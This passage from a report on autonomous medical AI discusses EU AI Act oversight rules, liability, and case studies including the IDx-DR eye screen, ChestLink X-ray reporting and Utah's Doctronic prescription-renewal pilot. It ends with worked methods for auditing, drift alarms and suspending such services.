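Article 14 might never apply to medical devices directly. The AI Act divides product safety laws into two groups. It imposes its requirements directly on high-risk AI in products from the first group, which currently includes medical devices. For the second group, which includes cars and aircraft, most of the requirements don't apply directly, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes rules under the product's own law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the second group, as part of a proposal to change the MDR.

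For the valve robot, this would remove the clash between the two laws. The manufacturer would include a stop button only if it made the operation safer. New rules under the MDR could still require human oversight, but the Commission could write them with an exception for dangerous interruptions.

It would also remove protections that Annex I doesn't clearly contain. The MDCG notes that the MDR doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. Annex I gives no general right to override a device's output, and its benefit-risk test isn't designed to protect a patient from discrimination. A manufacturer would still have to deal with automation bias as a use error, but only if it identified the risk and couldn't design it out. Much of the opposition from doctors' organisations and consumer groups is to these losses.

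The dispute over the proposal was still unresolved in July 2026. The doctors' point about rights doesn't imply that every surgical step needs an immediate stop. Lawmakers could keep Article 14 for medical devices and add a sentence allowing manufacturers to delay or block an intervention that would endanger the patient. That would give the MDCG's advice legal force. It would also keep Article 14 in force for the many devices, such as image-reading software, whose outputs can be overridden without immediate physical danger.

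The debate over the Omnibus also concerned an exemption for machinery, but that exemption alone probably wouldn't cover surgical robots, which are medical devices as well as machines. Under the MDCG's explanation, a surgical robot is high-risk because it is a medical device that a notified body has to assess, and this remains true even if the AI Act stops applying directly to machines in factories. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid Article 14 would therefore need the separate change for medical devices.

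Technical standards could settle some of the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act, and a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The MDCG's 2025 guidance mentions work on standards for quality management and for data and bias. Ada Health wrote in 2024 that it couldn't fully assess what the Act would require until the standards existed.

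A general oversight standard probably won't define a safe state for every operation. It could more usefully require manufacturers to list the moments when stopping is dangerous, measure how clinicians use the stop at those moments, and set a maximum delay before a stop command takes effect. For the valve robot, that maximum might be the five seconds it takes to inflate the balloon plus the time to deflate it. A manufacturer that wanted a 20-minute delay would have to explain why it couldn't create a safe stopping point sooner.

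## Responsibility and monitoring when no clinician reviews each case

A clinician who reviews every case corrects errors, may be the first to notice that the software has got worse, and gives an injured patient someone to ask about what happened. If a hospital ends this review, someone else has to take over those jobs. A few AI systems already decide cases alone or are being prepared to do so, and their developers and regulators have handled this in different ways.

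### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a disease known as diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye tests, and many don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore. It works like this:

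1. A member of staff at a family doctor's clinic photographs the patient's retinas.
2. The software checks the quality of the images and prompts for new ones if they are too poor.
3. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, its report refers the patient to an eye specialist.
4. Otherwise, the report recommends another test in 12 months.

The device is not for people who already have symptoms such as blurred vision, since they need a specialist anyway.

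*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the device at 10 primary care clinics and compared its results with an independent reading centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the device found 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device.

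Later results depend on what researchers measured. When van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested the device in a Dutch diabetes programme, its sensitivity was 91% on one grading scale for retinopathy and 68% on another. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) measured access instead, in a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye test, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. The device can therefore miss some cases and still find more disease than referral does when most referred patients never see the specialist.

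However, only 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result saw a specialist, so a clinic where AI reads the images without a clinician still needs someone to phone patients who have not seen one.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for wrong diagnoses if the clinic uses the device properly and on the patients it is meant for. The American Medical Association adopted a similar principle in 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage this liability and should insure themselves against it. This seems fair to family doctors, most of whom couldn't have caught the error by looking at the images themselves. But if the clinic tests someone who already has blurred vision, or loses an abnormal result, the patient has to claim against the clinic.

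### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that issues the final report on a chest X-ray only when it is highly confident that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal. It defers the rest to radiologists. Oxipit introduces the software in stages. ChestLink first runs on the hospital's past X-rays, then radiologists check its reports on new patients, and finally it reports alone.

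*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of the total workload. It would also have cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding.

This result is usually reported as a sensitivity of 99.1%. But of the 130 X-rays ChestLink would have cleared, 10 were abnormal, about 1 in 13. Although that share would be much lower in a clinic with healthier patients, it is the figure a hospital should check when it audits the cleared X-rays.

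### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, an American telehealth company, concerns treatment. State officials signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026. Doctronic's AI renews a clinician's existing prescriptions for another 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The pilot covers about 190 drugs. The list in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes antihistamines and vitamins, but also two blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Mistakes with the last three can be fatal. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs.

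A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes her to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back for review.

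The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 patients average little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a much stricter requirement of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement doesn't contain it. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%.

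Becker's also reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The agreement requires the company to protect the state from claims and leaves injured patients free to sue the company.

### Five months of results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information first, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

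For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first physician questioned about 65 of these, and about 22 received approval from neither physician. In Phase 3, most of those 22 would go to the pharmacy without any physician seeing them. The physicians had asked for more information rather than found an error, so the figure is not an estimate of how many patients would be harmed.

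The 97% figure is generous because second physicians apparently saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Physicians found the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it didn't approve. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That change would make the earlier results less informative about the new version.

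The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't show that the AI is safe to use alone. It points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. This is a good objection because the reviewers saw only what the AI had asked about, so they might not have learned of a symptom such as swollen ankles.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit through deliberate misuse. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

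In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's complaint about Phase 1 but not its complaint about later phases.

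Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, however, physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Utah's results therefore don't yet show how the AI performs without physician review.

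### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes accidents in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

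A radiologist expected to countersign 400 AI reports in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She will miss errors, and the hospital can blame her for them because she signed the reports. Removing her from the process would at least prevent that.

Utah has partly dealt with this problem. A renewal still carries the name of a prescriber, who may never have had contact with the patient. The agreement protects that prescriber from state discipline if her only role was to be named. It seems right that she shouldn't lose her licence over a decision she didn't make. But the agreement doesn't clearly protect her from a lawsuit, and a patient who reads the label may reasonably think the prescriber considered the case. A newer Utah pilot, in which AI prescribes acne creams, will also put a clinician's name on prescriptions that no person writes, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne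 Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Removing the physician can also shift blame to someone else involved in the case. In Utah that could be the pharmacist, whom the agreement treats as an additional layer of oversight. The pharmacist can send a renewal back but didn't hear the patient's answers. The company could even blame the patient, arguing that she should have mentioned a symptom.

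Whether removing clinician review clarifies responsibility therefore depends on who has agreed to take it. Digital Diagnostics' promise lets patients claim against a company that can change the product. Utah's arrangements were vaguer at first. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the licensing board, lists changes to Doctronic's terms to "clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also included clearer liability provisions in a second renewal pilot, with August AI.

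Insurance doesn't replace everything a physician provides. A licensing board can suspend a careless doctor, but Utah's board can only advise the state about Doctronic. A patient who gets the wrong drug may also want to know why. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which would help if someone is willing to go through the log with her.

### The EU's new product liability rules

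The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will give injured patients a stronger claim against the manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft act in September 2025. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have a weaker claim, because a directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties.

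The directive classifies software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was negligent. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

A patient could find it very hard to prove a defect in an AI system, so the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that a defect is likely.

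The directive still leaves a gap. Suppose an autonomous eye test misses a woman's retinopathy and she loses the sight in one eye. The manufacturer had disclosed that the test misses about one in eight cases, and the test was performing as specified. A court might well decide that the product wasn't defective. She would then have no claim under the directive, and if the clinic followed the instructions, she would probably have none against the clinic either.

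A patient injured by an AI error within the system's stated performance may have no claim, just as patients often can't claim against a doctor who made an understandable mistake. But a manufacturer can predict how often its system will make errors and spread the cost across all tests. If 1 test in 10,000 leads to an injury worth €200,000, a charge of €20 per test would compensate every victim without anyone having to prove a defect. A developer's voluntary promise to compensate patients could also cover these injuries, if its wording includes errors within the stated performance.

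An injured patient's own conduct can reduce her compensation, so a company might argue that a patient who gave a chatbot wrong answers should receive less. Courts will have to decide how much care to expect from a frightened or confused patient who had no clinician to help her. Hospitals also have duties under the AI Act and national law, so a hospital that ignored warnings about a device could still be liable.

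### How many cases to audit

Compensation comes after the harm, and to prevent further harm, someone has to notice when the software gets worse. The obvious method is for clinicians to check a random sample of its decisions.

Suppose that the error rate is normally 1%, and the hospital wants to know if it rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases it has to audit is approximately

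*n* = [(1.645√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]²

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the normal error rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the higher one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 1% and 2%, the answer is 793, or about 800 cases. The auditors would expect 8 errors among them at the normal rate and 16 at the higher one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

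The software keeps treating patients while the auditors collect those 800 cases. The table shows how many patients it treats in that time and how many errors the rise causes.

| Share of cases audited | Patients treated | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,000 | 160 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 80 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 40 |
| 100% | 800 | 8 |

At 1,000 patients a week, an audit of 5% of cases would take 16 weeks to reach 800 cases. A larger deterioration would take far fewer cases to detect, roughly 100 if the error rate rose to 5%.

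This assumes that the auditor is always right. If she wrongly marks 1% of correct decisions as errors, the hospital needs about 1,400 audited cases, which means about 28,000 patients are exposed at a 5% sample. In Utah, the first physician questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. Detecting a rise from 9% to 10% would take more than 5,000 audited cases, or over 100,000 patients at a 5% sample. Phase 3 of the pilot would therefore be a weak safeguard against gradual deterioration if the auditors only recorded whether they agreed. It would be stronger if two physicians settled each disagreement before it counted as an error.

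The hospital could also audit intensively at first and after every software update, then less often once the results are stable. Phase 2 of Utah's agreement roughly does this. If physicians review every renewal for 1,000 patients, they have enough cases to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

### Errors too rare for an audit

Some errors are so rare that a random audit will almost certainly miss them. Suppose the software makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases. It would probably make one or two such mistakes among 16,000 patients, but a random audit of 800 of their cases would have only an 8% chance of including any.

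A fixed rule in the software can prevent errors that someone has anticipated. It might block any renewal of a blood thinner together with a drug that greatly raises the risk of bleeding, whatever the AI recommends. Utah's pilot has a rule like this against controlled substances. The hospital can also audit renewals of dangerous drugs more heavily than renewals of safer ones. A physician who reviews every flecainide renewal and 2% of antihistamine renewals will use her time better than one who reviews 5% of everything.

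The hospital depends on reports from patients, pharmacists and other doctors to find errors that nobody anticipated. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain to the state and report any harm it becomes aware of. But if a patient has a stroke two weeks after the AI refused to renew her blood thinner, the hospital treating her may never learn about the refusal. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that the software is safe or that nobody linked the harm to it.

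Following up outcomes reduces this problem. The operator can match its patients to hospital records and count admissions in the month after each decision. For an eye test, it can check how many people with a normal result are later found to have advanced disease. Follow-up takes years for a slow disease, so it works better as a check on the audit than as an early warning.

### Drift alarms

An automatic alarm can react faster than a review of sampled cases because it uses every case. It tracks things the operator can measure without knowing the right answer, such as the share of poor-quality images or the share of requests the AI approves.

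In Utah the AI approved 72% of requests. By the same formula, a rise to 76% would be detectable after about 750 requests, without a physician reviewing any of them. The cause might be harmless, such as a healthier group of patients, or it might be an update that made the system skip a question. The alarm doesn't show which, so a person still has to investigate.

A drift alarm can also miss a serious problem. If the AI starts approving the wrong 72% of cases, the approval rate doesn't change and nothing triggers the alarm, so the alarm can't replace the audit.

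### Suspending the whole service

Stopping one action protects one patient, but a fault in shared software can affect everyone who uses it that day. The operator therefore needs a rule for suspending the service, and should write it before the pilot starts, when nobody yet has a reason to argue about a particular result. For prescription renewals, the rule might be:

- After one confirmed grave error, suspend renewals of that drug the same day until someone has found the cause.
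- After 13 errors in 800 audited cases, suspend all automatic renewals.
- After a drift alarm, have physicians approve each renewal in advance until someone has explained the change.
- If the audits are late or incomplete, suspend automatic renewals as well.

If auditors check the total every week, the chance of a false alarm will rise above the 5% used in the calculation, so the limit should allow for repeated checks.

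The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason. However, the agreement lists what to measure but does not specify what result would trigger a suspension. The office also relies mainly on monthly reports, so a fault could affect patients for weeks before an official learns of it.

Suspension also interrupts care, which matters more for a blood thinner than for an eye test. If the service handles 1,000 renewals a week and a physician needs six minutes for each, the operator needs 100 hours of physicians' time each week to replace it. The operator could keep enough physicians on call, or arrange for pharmacists to give patients a few days' supply. Without such a plan, officials may hesitate to suspend a faulty service because so many patients depend on it.

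Patients the software has already treated also need follow-up. If an update caused the fault, the operator should find everyone whose prescription the AI renewed since that update and contact those at highest risk first. It can do this only if it recorded which software version made each decision. When the service restarts, physicians should again review every decision before it takes effect, as in Phase 1, because the repaired software is still unproven.
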